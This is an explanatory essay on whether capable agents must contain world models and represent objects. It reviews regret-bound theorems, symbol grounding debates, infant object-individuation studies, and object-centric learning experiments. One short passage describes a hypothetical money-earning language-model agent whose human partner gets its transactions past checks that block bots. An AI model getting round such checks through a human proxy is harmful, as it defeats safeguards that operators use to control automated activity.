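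The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

This is the regret bound, and δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Suppose a robot stands at a door that sticks, so that a push shuts it only 30% of the time. Someone who doesn't know this figure can learn it by letting the robot choose between two tasks. In both, the robot raises an arm and then pushes the open door 100 times, reopening it whenever necessary. In the first task, it raises its left arm and succeeds if the door shuts at most k times. In the second, it raises its right arm and succeeds if the door shuts more than k times. Raising an arm has no effect on the door, but it shows which task the robot has chosen.

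A good robot raises its right arm when k is 10, because the door will almost certainly shut more than 10 times, and its left arm when k is 50. If the questioner increases k one step at a time, an optimal robot switches arms at 30, the median number of times the door will shut. The questioner subtracts a half and divides by 100 to estimate the probability of the door shutting at 0.295. The questioner can recover the whole table of probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

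A much worse robot reveals nearly as much. With a δ of 0.5, it need only do half as well as the best possible robot, but it would still have to switch between 28 and 32. If it switched earlier or later, it would be choosing a task less than half as likely to succeed as the other.

Richens and colleagues prove that if p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

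The 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201, because each push takes two steps of the sequence and the arm takes one. With p at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the bound is about 0.15 at depth 21, 0.048 at depth 201 and 0.015 at depth 2,001. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. At depth 2,001, an agent with a δ of 0.9 has a bound of about 0.046, slightly tighter than the far more reliable agent's bound at depth 201.

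The error bound is weak for rare events. If an action causes an explosion one time in a thousand, the bound at depth 201 with a δ of 0.1 is about 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. An agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions and behave as though explosions never happened. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or skill can have a sparse model that covers only the more common events.

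They tested a simpler form of questioning on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. For agents with 500 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600. For those with 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031. Deeper questions barely helped with the inexperienced agents, presumably because they had learned the wrong probabilities.

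Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method worked anyway, which is encouraging. But the agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the questions can recover a model known to be there, not that an agent built without one would acquire one.

### Agents that escape the theorem

Short-sighted agents don't need to know the probabilities. Suppose the robot has to meet every goal with its first action, and can push the door or kick it. To choose well, it needs to know only that a push is at least as likely to shut the door as a kick. That would be true if a push worked 90% of the time and a kick 10%, or if both worked 2% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limits on any single probability.

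The bumper robot and a program that always runs from the bee chasing it could both be agents of this kind. They may keep going for hours, but they make one immediate choice at a time, and nobody can give them a new goal with many steps. So Brooks can be right about robots like these while Richens and colleagues are right about general agents. The disagreement is over Brooks's larger claim that all intelligent behaviour can arise in the same way.

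Even there, the theorem does not entirely rule out Brooks's view, because the questioner extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that these choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The information could be spread over thousands of routines, none of which represents the door. Similarly, Bob's recording of the gas contained its temperature, but he may never have calculated it. Such an agent would count against the idea that a capable agent consults a central map, but not against Brooks's approach to robots.

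An agent might also be very capable without meeting the theorem's conditions. A household robot might do every ordinary job well but be very bad at shutting a door at most 30 times in 100 pushes, which no household needs it to do. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals, and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work as well.

The original goals are enormous when written out, because they list every acceptable sequence separately, and there are about 3 × 10^25 ways for a door to shut exactly 30 times in 100 pushes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough. For instance, the robot might have to choose between one push that shuts the door, which has a chance of 0.3, and three pushes in a row that fail to, which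 has a chance of 0.343. It should choose the three failures. If the alternative is four failures in a row, which has a chance of 0.24, it should choose the single success. These two choices by an optimal robot place the probability that a push shuts the door between about 0.276 and 0.318.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. The limit matters because a robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would always do at least half as well as the best possible robot, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the probabilities. Below the limit, an observer can still estimate the probabilities from a randomising agent's choices, but less precisely. For the sticking door at depth 201 with a δ of 0.1, the bound on the error rises from 0.048 to about 0.074.

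The other extension matters more for embedded agents, which never see the whole state of their world. Cifuentes proves that the theorem holds even for an agent with incomplete observations. Taken literally, this includes an agent that can't see anything, to which every state looks the same. Such an agent can still achieve the goal because there is no time limit. It can wander at random until it happens to reach the door and push it, as many times as necessary, though it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Its only real decision is which arm to raise at the start, and for that it has to know how often a push succeeds.

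The theorem applies to an embedded agent only if its goals are stated in terms of the true states of the world, such as the state of the door rather than the agent's view of it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a blind robot with goals about what it sees would have nothing to learn. Cifuentes leaves open how much an observer could recover in less extreme cases, and adds that the result may fail if the agent also has to be quick.

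### States without parts

Even if the theorem is accepted in full, it gives no reason to think that the agent represents doors. The questioner starts with a list of states and has to name them to ask about them. In the experiment, the recovered model was a table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Renumbering the states would not affect the proof. The door and the robot's arms come only from the description of the example.

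The model can also leave out which parts of a state affect which others. Suppose each state includes whether a lamp is on and whether there is a shadow on the wall. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of these affects the other, because it only needs to know how likely each combination is after each action. It would need to know more if the environment changed, for example if someone hung a curtain between the lamp and the wall.

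The theorem strengthens the argument from size in one respect. An agent that could achieve every deep goal in the room with ten things would have to encode the room's full table of probabilities, at least approximately, in its choices. A small agent could do this only if the probabilities followed from a much shorter description, such as a separate table for each thing. That description need not be in terms of objects, as the example of the two pendulums joined by a spring shows.

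## How the question differs from the symbol grounding problem

In the sticking door example, the questioner gave the robot goals about the door's states, and the proof assumed that the robot would connect those goals with the right door. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining how something inside a system comes to be about a thing such as a door. Demski and Garrabrant mention this problem right after their sentence about tables and chairs, so readers could easily assume that an agent's symbols can't mean anything unless its model contains objects.

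### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) criticised the theory that thinking consists entirely of manipulating symbols by rules. In this theory, the symbols have arbitrary shapes, and the rules depend only on those shapes. An onlooker may be able to read the symbols as being about horses or chess pieces, but in Harnad's view that meaning comes from the onlooker, as the meaning of a printed book comes from its readers.

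Harnad gives the example of someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters. He thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, although cryptologists have managed something similar with ancient scripts by relying on their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language. A system that has only symbols is in the same position, and adding everything ever written in Chinese would not help it.

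Defenders of the theory replied that the symbols would have meaning if they were connected to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right way to connect them is almost the whole problem of explaining thought.

Harnad's proposal starts from the senses. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the agent keeps a copy of it, which Harnad calls an iconic representation. The agent can judge how alike two sights are by laying one copy over another. But it can't tell which sights are horses this way, because there are too many copies and they blend into one another. It also needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything the agent might confuse with them. A few feature detectors may be innate, but the agent has to learn most of them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could do this by guessing the name for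 each copy and receiving corrections.

The detector lets the agent use the name "horse" reliably when horses are present. If it also has a name for stripes, it can define "zebra" as "horse" plus "stripes" and recognise the first zebra it ever sees. The new word is connected to the world through the old ones. Harnad reports in his blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary.

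### Where the categories come from

The proposal explains how a name connects to a category, but the category comes from the teacher who corrects the network. Suppose the teacher accepts the word "dax" only when a horse is casting a shadow. The same network, trained on the same scenes, would learn to detect daxes, and "dax" would be as well grounded as "horse".

In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a later exchange with a chatbot, Harnad describes categories as "sets of things that you have to do THIS and not THAT with". Doing "this" might mean fleeing, collecting something or giving it the right name. An agent's categories therefore depend on what it has to do. An agent that only needs to keep out of the way could have a single category for horses, carts and falling trees.

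There may also be no features for a detector to find. Critics had argued that the members of many everyday categories share nothing that the senses could pick up. Chairs seem to be an example, since some are beanbags. Harnad replied that nobody had yet looked properly for the common features. He thought that categories people sort by their senses alone must have such features, because otherwise people couldn't sort them successfully. More abstract categories, he thought, may be built from the names of other categories.

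The copy that the detector works on is supposed to preserve the shape of the horse, so something must already have separated the horse from the field behind it. In a note, Harnad mentions the problem of telling a figure from its background, but he doesn't try to solve it.

His definition of a zebra also seems to need objects, because the agent has to know that the stripes are on the horse. When a brown horse stands beside a striped deckchair, the horse and stripe detectors both respond, but there is no zebra. The agent could avoid this mistake by representing the horse as one thing with its own properties, or by checking that both detectors are responding to the same patch of the image, which requires locations but not objects.

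In Harnad's scheme, a detector can respond to a horse today and a horse tomorrow without the agent considering whether they are the same horse, so nothing in the agent's model has to persist. Harnad claims only that some names must be directly grounded, not that "horse" must be one of them. He also allows that two people may start from different sets of directly grounded names.

The scheme could work with no objects at all. A weather station that has learned to detect warm air and humid air could define "muggy" as "warm" & "humid". "Muggy" would inherit its grounding just as "zebra" does, and the station could build longer descriptions in the same way, though none of its words would stand for an object.

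### Meaning and trust

Demski and Garrabrant say little about how their problem differs from Harnad's, except that they want a formal analysis that increases trust in a system. Harnad, by contrast, wanted to explain how human thoughts come to have meaning. He writes in a note that grounding is strictly a problem for the study of minds, not for AI in general. An engineer has no reason to want grounding if ungrounded symbols can do everything the engineer needs, although Harnad suspected that grounding would improve robots and machine vision.

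He proposes two tests of whether a system's symbols have meanings of their own. The first is whether the symbols combine systematically, as the words of a language do. The second is whether the system can tell apart, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to.

Nobody can run the second test on every object, and a supervisor needs to know about the untested cases. Suppose a robot has correctly named 10,000 chairs using a neural network, but nobody knows which features the network uses. If it looks for four legs, it will miss the first office chair it meets and may mistake a large dog for a chair. The robot's word "chair" is correctly connected to the chairs it has seen, but its supervisor can't tell whether the robot will also use the word correctly for new objects. A formal analysis would have to cover these untested cases, which helps explain why Demski and Garrabrant want a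 model with parts that people can understand.

Their paper comes closer to Harnad's problem when it discusses how an agent fits itself into its picture of the world. A physical theory describes the world from no particular viewpoint, so the agent has to work out how its experience relates to that description. They discuss the suggestion that it could use a separate "bridging hypothesis" to do this. For example, a robot might have a perfect plan of a building, showing every chair and two identical cameras, but not know which camera was sending it pictures. The plan would already be divided into objects, and the bridging hypothesis would connect it to what the robot sees. Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure this is the right structure, and they remark that it isn't how anyone imagines babies learning.

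### A thermostat and a list of chairs

The symbol grounding problem is to explain what makes an internal symbol about chairs, whereas the object claim concerns whether an agent needs such a symbol. We could answer either question without answering the other.

The metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat bends by an amount that depends closely on the room's temperature, but no part of the thermostat represents the room, the heater or any other object. Harnad might object that the thermostat has no symbols to ground, since he uses it as an example of something that behaves as if it followed a rule but contains no explicit rule. That objection doesn't apply to the weather station, which has names and combines them.

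A database can be thoroughly divided into objects without being tied to any real ones. Suppose a programmer testing software for a furniture shop fills a database with 500 invented chairs. Each chair has a number, a colour, a price and a place in the warehouse, and it keeps them until someone changes the record.

Now suppose the shop stocks its warehouse to match the list and has a clerk update the list after every sale. The same rows then refer to real chairs, although nothing inside the database has changed. Someone who examined only the database could tell that it was divided into objects, but not whether its rows referred to real ones.

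SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, had a model with objects but no link to physical things. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how SHRDLU moved blocks, cones and balls around a simulated world in response to typed instructions. It had a rule that no two blocks could be in the same place. But its word "block" referred only to blocks in the simulation, because Winograd had programmed it that way.

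Some tasks involve both questions. Ontology identification, for instance, means finding the part of a model that corresponds to a thing someone cares about, so the model must have such a part, and that part must be connected to the world in the right way.

### An encyclopaedia in Linear A

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, treats grounding as a practical question about whether one agent can learn about the world from another's symbols. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. It is useless to an English speaker until someone finds a short text in both languages. The English speaker can then use the encyclopaedia to learn about the whole world.

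The short text contains hardly any of that information. It works as a key because the encyclopaedia's author and the English speaker both formed their concepts by dealing with the same world. If the encyclopaedia were random text, a key that turned it into truths about the world would have to contain all the information itself, so it would be enormous.

In Armstrong's account, each agent has features, such as "rabbit" or "the number of people in the room", and probabilities that relate them to one another. Agent B regards one of agent A's features as perfectly grounded if B's interpretation of it always matches one of B's own features, meaning that B gives the same probabilities to the values of both, whatever B has observed.

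Real agents seldom meet this standard. If A is in the room and B is outside, B should trust A's count of the people there more than its own guess, but not if they swap places. Armstrong therefore expects grounding to be imperfect, and he thinks B can judge it only by gathering evidence about what A knows.

Some of that evidence can come from the symbols themselves. Suppose B thinks that A's word "gavagai" (Quine's example) is equally likely to mean a rabbit or a cooked meal, and that "snark" means fur. The encyclopaedia gives a probability of 0.98 that a gavagai has snark. If B would expect such a high figure nine times in ten for rabbits but one time in a hundred for meals, B should now consider "rabbit" 90 times as likely as "meal".

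This method can show that a feature matches nothing in the world. Armstrong doesn't require the world to have sharp boundaries where the features do, since people can talk about human beings without being able to define them in terms of physics. But the method applies to features that the agents already have and gives little guidance about which ones they should have. One kitchen robot might track the number of chairs, and another the area of clear floor. Both quantities can be perfectly grounded, and which is more useful depends on whether the robot has to seat guests or mop.

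A short key suggests that two agents divide up the world in similar ways, so English speakers would need less help with an encyclopaedia written in terms of tables and chairs. That is a good reason for its author to use those terms when writing for English speakers, but it doesn't show that the author needed them for anything else.

Armstrong's account also can't always show which features an agent has. In one of his examples, A feels fear and disgust together when it is cold and at no other time. B can treat the combination as a single feature called "cold" and use it to predict the temperature. The feature is well grounded by B's standard, but A doesn't have it. Similarly, when the robot reached for two cups at once, an observer could read out the left cup even though no single variable represented it.

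### The dispute over language models

A language model that learns only from text is in much the same position as the student with the Chinese dictionary, except that it computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether those vectors can be about anything beyond the text. They separate five things that researchers call grounding, and argue that Harnad's problem concerns only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. They reject Harnad's solution because it connects names to sensory representations, which are also inside the agent and must themselves be connected to the things they represent. Harnad had written that this connection is purely causal and runs from the horse through the senses to the detector.

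Coelho Mollo and Millière think that causal relations to the world are necessary for grounding but not enough. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions. An internal state must have a causal relation to something in the world that lets it carry information about that thing. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state for carrying that information.

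The second condition allows for mistakes. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no function that it could fail to perform. Some cells in the visual cortex evolved to respond to edges, so if one of them fires when no edge is present, it misrepresents the scene.

These cells also show that, under this theory, grounding doesn't require representing objects. The cell represents an edge whether the edge belongs to a chair, a shadow or a stripe on the wallpaper. A system could have thousands of states like this without combining any of them into a representation of a chair.

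Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss other, similar cases. They suggest that a model could learn the arrangement of the colours from text, because "red" may appear near "orange" more often than near "green". They also cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave language models small grids made of text characters and taught them words for directions. The largest model could apply the words in new grids, even when the researchers had rotated the grids. Colours and directions are not objects, and they are partly defined by their relations to one another.

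For chatbots, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the extra training that makes answers more accurate, because this training favours internal states that carry information about the facts. They suggest more tentatively that learning to predict moves in a board game could select states that represent the board.

Vafa and colleagues' Othello networks suggest a complication, because they could get the legal moves right from a wrong board. If training had selected the networks' states for carrying information about legal moves, then by the two conditions those states would represent the available moves rather than the discs on the squares.

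In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a more general version of this possibility, that a language model's content "need not line up neatly, or at all, with human concepts". People wrote the training text, but training selects whatever helps the model with prediction, reward or control. If this is right, showing that an agent's representations are grounded would not support the ordinary-object claim.

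Two readers objected to the whole approach in the comments. One pointed out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. The other asked how a language model differs from an industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also select because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a system with grounded states understands anything, so the thermometer example doesn't count against their view. The controller is harder to rule out as a grounded system, and if it satisfies their conditions, it is another one with no objects in its model.

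In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad replies that Coelho Mollo and Millière are discussing something other than what he meant. He agrees that most words can get their meaning indirectly, through other words, which is how a blind person can learn a great deal about colour. But enough words must be grounded directly, through an ability to recognise and manipulate the things they refer to. "Apple" is directly grounded for someone who can pick out apples and handle them. A model with only text can't do this, however much text it has, though Harnad thinks a robot that learned to do it might be able to ground its words.

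This comes closer to requiring objects, because a robot that has to pick up an apple must separate it from the bowl. But Harnad's standard is a robot that nobody could distinguish from a person over a lifetime of talking and acting. Such a robot would have to recognise chairs because people do. An agent that never had to pass for a person could be very capable without meeting that standard, so Harnad's argument doesn't show that it needs to recognise chairs. In the continuing dispute about meaning, Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters but maintains that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

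Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend a related view in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They take intelligence to involve motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They think a system can predict well without grounding, as language models do, but that it needs grounding for the other three, because an agent that only manipulates symbols has no basis for preferring one state to another and so can't pursue goals or learn which actions help. They accept that different definitions could lead to different conclusions.

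The grounding they require can apply to whole states. Suppose the lift controller gave each of its 400 numbered situations a value based on people's actual waiting times. The values would come from outside the table, and the controller could use them to choose what to do. Situation 212 would then be grounded in the sense that matters for motivation, even though it has no parts.

Ma and Narayanan illustrate intelligence without a body with an imaginary language model that runs on a server and has to earn a certain amount of money online. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each kind of work pays, and adjusts its plans. It would probably have to keep track of particular files, accounts and payments, which persist and have properties of their own. The example therefore fits the object claim fairly well, but not the ordinary-object claim, and Ma and Narayanan say that an agent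 can be intelligent without any intuitions about the physical world. However, their agent has a human partner who transfers money and gets it past checks that block bots. The partner only follows instructions, but can use a person's knowledge of ordinary objects to carry them out.

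## Whether learners that represent objects do better

Even if an agent doesn't need to represent objects, it may learn faster if it does. Researchers have tested this by comparing learning systems that have built-in places for representing objects with similar systems that don't. They have also looked for object representations in systems that weren't designed to have them. These studies can show that representing objects helps a learner, or that object representations emerge without being built in, but not that a capable learner must have them.

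### What infants keep track of

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that human infants understand objects through a few basic principles. Cohesion means an object keeps a single boundary and moves as a whole, continuity means it follows a connected path through space and time, and contact means objects affect each other only when they touch. Where these principles hold, an agent saves a lot of work by treating each object separately.

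According to *The development of contour processing*, infants of three to four months see a partly hidden object as one thing if its two visible ends move together, but not if it stays still. Such an infant might see a chair behind a pillar as two things until someone pushed it. This fits the idea of an object as a collection of pieces that move together.

Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers time how long they look, assuming that they look longer at things they didn't expect. *Infants’ ability to use object kind information for object individuation* (Xu and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment by Spelke and colleagues with four-month-olds. The infants saw two screens with a gap between them. An object came out from the left of the left-hand screen and went back behind it. Then an identical object came out from the right of the right-hand screen and went back, but nothing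 ever crossed the gap.

In such experiments, the researchers then remove the screens to show either one object or two. Infants who look longer at the single object presumably expected two, and the four-month-olds behaved as if they did. They couldn't have inferred this from the objects' appearance, because the objects looked the same. But a single object could not have followed a connected path from one screen to the other without appearing in the gap.

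In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) adapted this method to test whether infants also use the kinds of objects they see to work out how many there are. They used a single wide screen, so the paths no longer showed how many objects there were. For example, a toy duck came out on one side and went back, and then a ball came out on the other. An adult would conclude from the difference in kind that there were two objects, and twelve-month-olds seemed to do the same. Ten-month-olds showed no surprise when the screen came down and there was only one object, although they succeeded when the paths made it clear that there were two. In *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000) found the same difference between the two ages when infants searched for hidden objects by hand.

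On this reading, a ten-month-old keeps track of objects before "duck" and "ball" help in counting them. In *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, Carey (1994) had already argued, against Quine and the psychologist Jean Piaget, that even young infants have the general concept of a physical object. If she is right, the object claim is true of infants for some time before the ordinary-object claim is fully true of them.

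But the ten-month-olds may have failed because the test required them to compare two separate events, one with a screen and one without. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) pointed out this requirement in *Object Individuation in Infancy*. Making that comparison may be harder than noticing that something is wrong within a single event. An infant could know that the duck and the ball were different and still not connect them with the display at the end.

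Age doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. Lin and colleagues (2024) report that infants can detect the change when a tall object goes behind a large screen and comes out short. Yet infants who know that a feature matters in an event may still fail to use it to tell two objects apart. Twelve-month-olds, for example, fail to use size to tell a large ball from a small one. Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) note that infants of this age use a difference in shape between two kinds of object but ignore a similar difference between objects of the same kind, such as two cups. They may be telling objects apart by kind, or they may succeed just because objects of different kinds, such as a duck and a ball, differ in more ways than two cups do.

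People also apply the principles flexibly. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, adults and children aged four to six watched events on a computer screen that broke the continuity principle, the contact principle, or the rule that solid things can't pass through each other. After a small amount of this evidence, they set the violated principle aside when predicting new events. The principles may therefore be starting assumptions that a learner can revise.

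These experiments show what infants expect, but not whether infants would learn more slowly if they didn't represent objects, because nobody can raise a comparison group that doesn't. Researchers can run that comparison with machines.

### PLATO and V-JEPA

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind described PLATO, a system modelled on this research with infants. One part of PLATO represented each object in a video frame as a list of 16 numbers, for up to eight objects. Another part predicted each object's numbers in the next frame from what all the objects had recently done. For comparison, the researchers built a model that represented the whole scene as a single list of 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's. The part of this model that made predictions had about four million more parameters than PLATO's.

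They trained both on 300,000 short computer-generated videos of balls and blocks rolling, falling and colliding. Then they showed each model possible and impossible events that were not in the training videos. In one impossible video, a ball rolled behind a pillar and came out from behind a second pillar without crossing the space between them, much as in the experiments with infants. The researchers made the impossible videos by splicing together frames from possible ones, so no single frame showed whether a video was possible. They measured a model's "surprise" by its total prediction error. A model passed a test if its error was larger for the impossible events, so guessing would pass half the tests.

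PLATO passed 89% of the tests of continuity and between 66% and 73% on each of the other four principles, which included solidity and the persistence of hidden objects. The undivided model passed about 70% of the tests of continuity and inertia and about half on the other three principles, no better than guessing. PLATO also needed fairly little video to learn, averaging 75% after the equivalent of 28 hours. Susan Hespos, an infant researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that learning from experience had gone far, "but only so far", and that the system based on research with babies had done much better.

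The comparison was uneven because the researchers gave PLATO information about which pixels belonged to which object in every frame, and which object was which from one frame to the next. This information can't fully explain PLATO's success, since PLATO failed every kind of test before training. But an undivided model given the same information might have done better, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of representing objects individually from the benefit of having information about where the objects are.

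PLATO's advantage was considerably smaller in some preliminary trials where the training videos were more like the tests. So representing objects may have helped PLATO mainly to apply what it had learned to unfamiliar events. If so, an agent that deals with the same few events every day would benefit less from representing objects.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a system with no built-in representation of objects. V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, learned from ordinary recordings of activities such as cooking and basketball. During training, it received videos with a large block missing. It predicted the numbers that another part of the network would have computed from the missing pixels, rather than the pixels themselves, and it learned how to compute those numbers at the same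 time. This lets the network ignore details it can't predict, such as the exact ripples on a pan of water.

V-JEPA was tested on three existing collections of paired videos, each pair with one possible and one impossible event. Its prediction error was larger for the impossible video in 98% of pairs in the first collection, 66% in the second and 62% in the third. Untrained networks came close to 50%. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, and two large models that learn mainly from text did only slightly better than the untrained networks. In more detailed tests on the first collection, a smaller version of V-JEPA scored 84% to 86% on permanence, continuity and constancy of shape.

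Researchers tested both V-JEPA and PLATO by measuring prediction error on pairs of videos, and neither system had seen the test events in training. Almost everything else differed. PLATO was trained and mainly tested in one simulated world, while V-JEPA was trained on real videos and evaluated on other people's tests, some of them computer-generated. One version of V-JEPA scored over 70% after training on only 128 hours of recordings, but the researchers replayed them about 2,000 times, for a total of 30 years of viewing. These figures are not a fair basis for saying which system learned faster or knew more.

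PLATO's undivided rival, which learned its 128 numbers by reconstructing pixels, did badly, and so did VideoMAEv2, which also works with pixels. PLATO's own codes came from reconstructing pixels too, yet it did well. Perhaps a learner that has to account for every pixel benefits from having the objects marked out for it, while a learner that can choose what to predict doesn't need this help. This is a guess from two very different experiments, but it would explain both results.

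V-JEPA did worst where objects affect each other. On collisions and solidity, the smaller version did not clearly improve on untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including that collisions were rare in the training videos, that the network's memory covers only three or four seconds, and that it watches but never acts. Representing each object separately might have helped here, because a collision changes what two particular objects do next. But separate representations are not enough for learning about interactions.

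### Objects in games and robot control

An agent has to learn what its actions do, which can take a very long time if it starts from pixels and single movements. In *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025) gave agents a list of the items in a game and the condition of each, such as "in inventory" for a potion. The agents could then choose a change, such as picking up the potion, and a ready-made skill would attempt it.

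Each change concerns a single item, so six items that can each be in four conditions give only 24 changes to try. The researchers' own agent, MEAD, takes advantage of this small number. Its model estimates only the probability that a chosen change will succeed in the current situation, rather than predicting the whole next situation. MEAD then looks for the sequence of changes most likely to reach the goal. It would choose two steps that each work 90% of the time, with a combined chance of 81%, over one step that works 70% of the time.

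In crafting games and a set of hard dungeon games, MEAD needed about a tenth as much experience as Dreamer-v3, a strong general-purpose method that also learns a world model. PPO, which learns no world model, needed about 10 million steps in the dungeon games, while Dreamer-v3 needed hundreds of thousands. All three methods had the list of items. Of four methods that learned from the raw dungeon games without the list, three still did poorly after 50 million steps, and the fourth was less efficient than PPO with the list.

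MEAD also reused what it had learned better than Dreamer-v3 did. Both explored a practice world containing all the items for 200,000 frames before moving to a new game. Dreamer-v3 earned no meaningful reward in the short time allowed there.

The results show that a supplied list of objects can help a great deal, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the objects, because the agents also received skills. An agent that can pick up a potion in one go has less to learn than one that must find out how to walk to it. MEAD and Dreamer-v3 both had objects, so the gap between them suggests that a learner gains more from objects if its model is designed to use them. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a network to produce the list, using labelled examples, and left discovering objects without labels for later work.

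*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared models that represent objects with one that does not. A simulated robot had to push a block to a target position. DINO-WM, the model without objects, split each image into 196 patches, described each patch with 384 numbers, and predicted how all of them would change. The object models summarised the same patches in a handful of "slots", which a separate network had learned to fill with one object each. The slots used 768 numbers in total, about 1% of DINO-WM's 75,264.

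The patch model succeeded in 91% of attempts. Replacing the patches with object slots and changing nothing else lowered success to 61%. A different way of training the predictor raised it to 76%. Hiding some of the objects during training then raised it to 89%. The predictor received information about a hidden object only at the first moment and had to predict its later movements from the rest of the scene.

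A model that can see an object's recent past can often predict well what the object will do next by assuming that it will carry on as before, so the model learns little about what happens when one object hits another. Hiding the object removes this shortcut. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), dividing a scene into objects identifies its parts, but a model must also represent how an action on one part affects the others.

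The object model with hiding was no better than the patch model at pushing the block, but it planned much faster, taking 673 seconds for 50 attempts compared with 5,763 for the patch model. For agents short of computing power, this is the best experimental support so far for the argument from compression. The experiment also shows that an agent with enough computing power could do just as well with patches.

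Nam and colleagues also asked questions about videos of colliding objects, including what would have happened if one object had not been there. With one network for filling the slots, hiding four of the seven objects during training raised the share of these questions answered correctly from 48% to 69%. With another, hiding two raised it from 41% to 60%, but hiding four lowered it to 34%. Every model in this test represented objects, because the program that answered the questions required them as input. The gains therefore show that one way of training an object model is better than another, but not whether a model without objects could have answered the questions.

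Slots may not be the best way to find objects. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues compared slot methods with segmentation models, which learn to outline things, usually from examples that people have marked. On crowded artificial scenes, the outlines from the best slot method overlapped the true ones by an average of 30%. Those from a segmentation model called HQES, which had never trained on such scenes, overlapped by 64%. The researchers conclude that separating objects is largely solved and that it is time to ask what the separation is useful for.

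The researchers tried using the outlines to recognise things against misleading backgrounds. A network that has mostly seen water birds over water may misjudge one standing in a wood. Cutting out the bird and classifying it alone removes the wood. On one difficult set of images, this was 78.5% accurate with outlines from HQES and 71.5% accurate with outlines from a slot method. But the program also has to choose the right cut-out from among many, which remains hard. In some tests the researchers let it use the correct answer to choose, to check whether the outlines were good enough.

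Rubinstein and colleagues also examined the wider claims for object-centric learning and found a consistent lack of experimental evidence that it lets systems learn from fewer examples or helps them find causes. MEAD's results provide some evidence of learning from fewer examples, but only with objects that somebody had already identified. The results with hidden objects are relevant to finding causes, but Nam and colleagues caution that their model learns which objects help to predict which others, and that these need not be the true causes.

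### Objects that nobody built in

The undivided models in these comparisons may represent objects more than they appear to. DINO-WM's patches came from DINOv2, a vision transformer, or network that divides an image into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each. DINOv2 learned without labels marking object boundaries, by producing consistent descriptions of different views of the same image.

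Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, found that these networks can learn something about objects without being designed to represent them. They trained a small classifier to predict whether two image patches belonged to the same object, using the numbers a network produced for each patch. The classifier was right 90.2% of the time with the large version of DINOv2, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Its accuracy was 82.9% with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, but only 76.3% with MAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels. Since all three networks are transformers, the difference probably comes from how they were trained.

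One of their test images contained two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In its middle layers, the classifier distinguished the individual cars, but in later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. So the network seems to separate individual objects first and then lose some of that separation as it classifies them. Infants also seem to rely on individuals before kinds, but their shift takes months of development, while the network's happens as it processes a single image, so the similarity may mean nothing.

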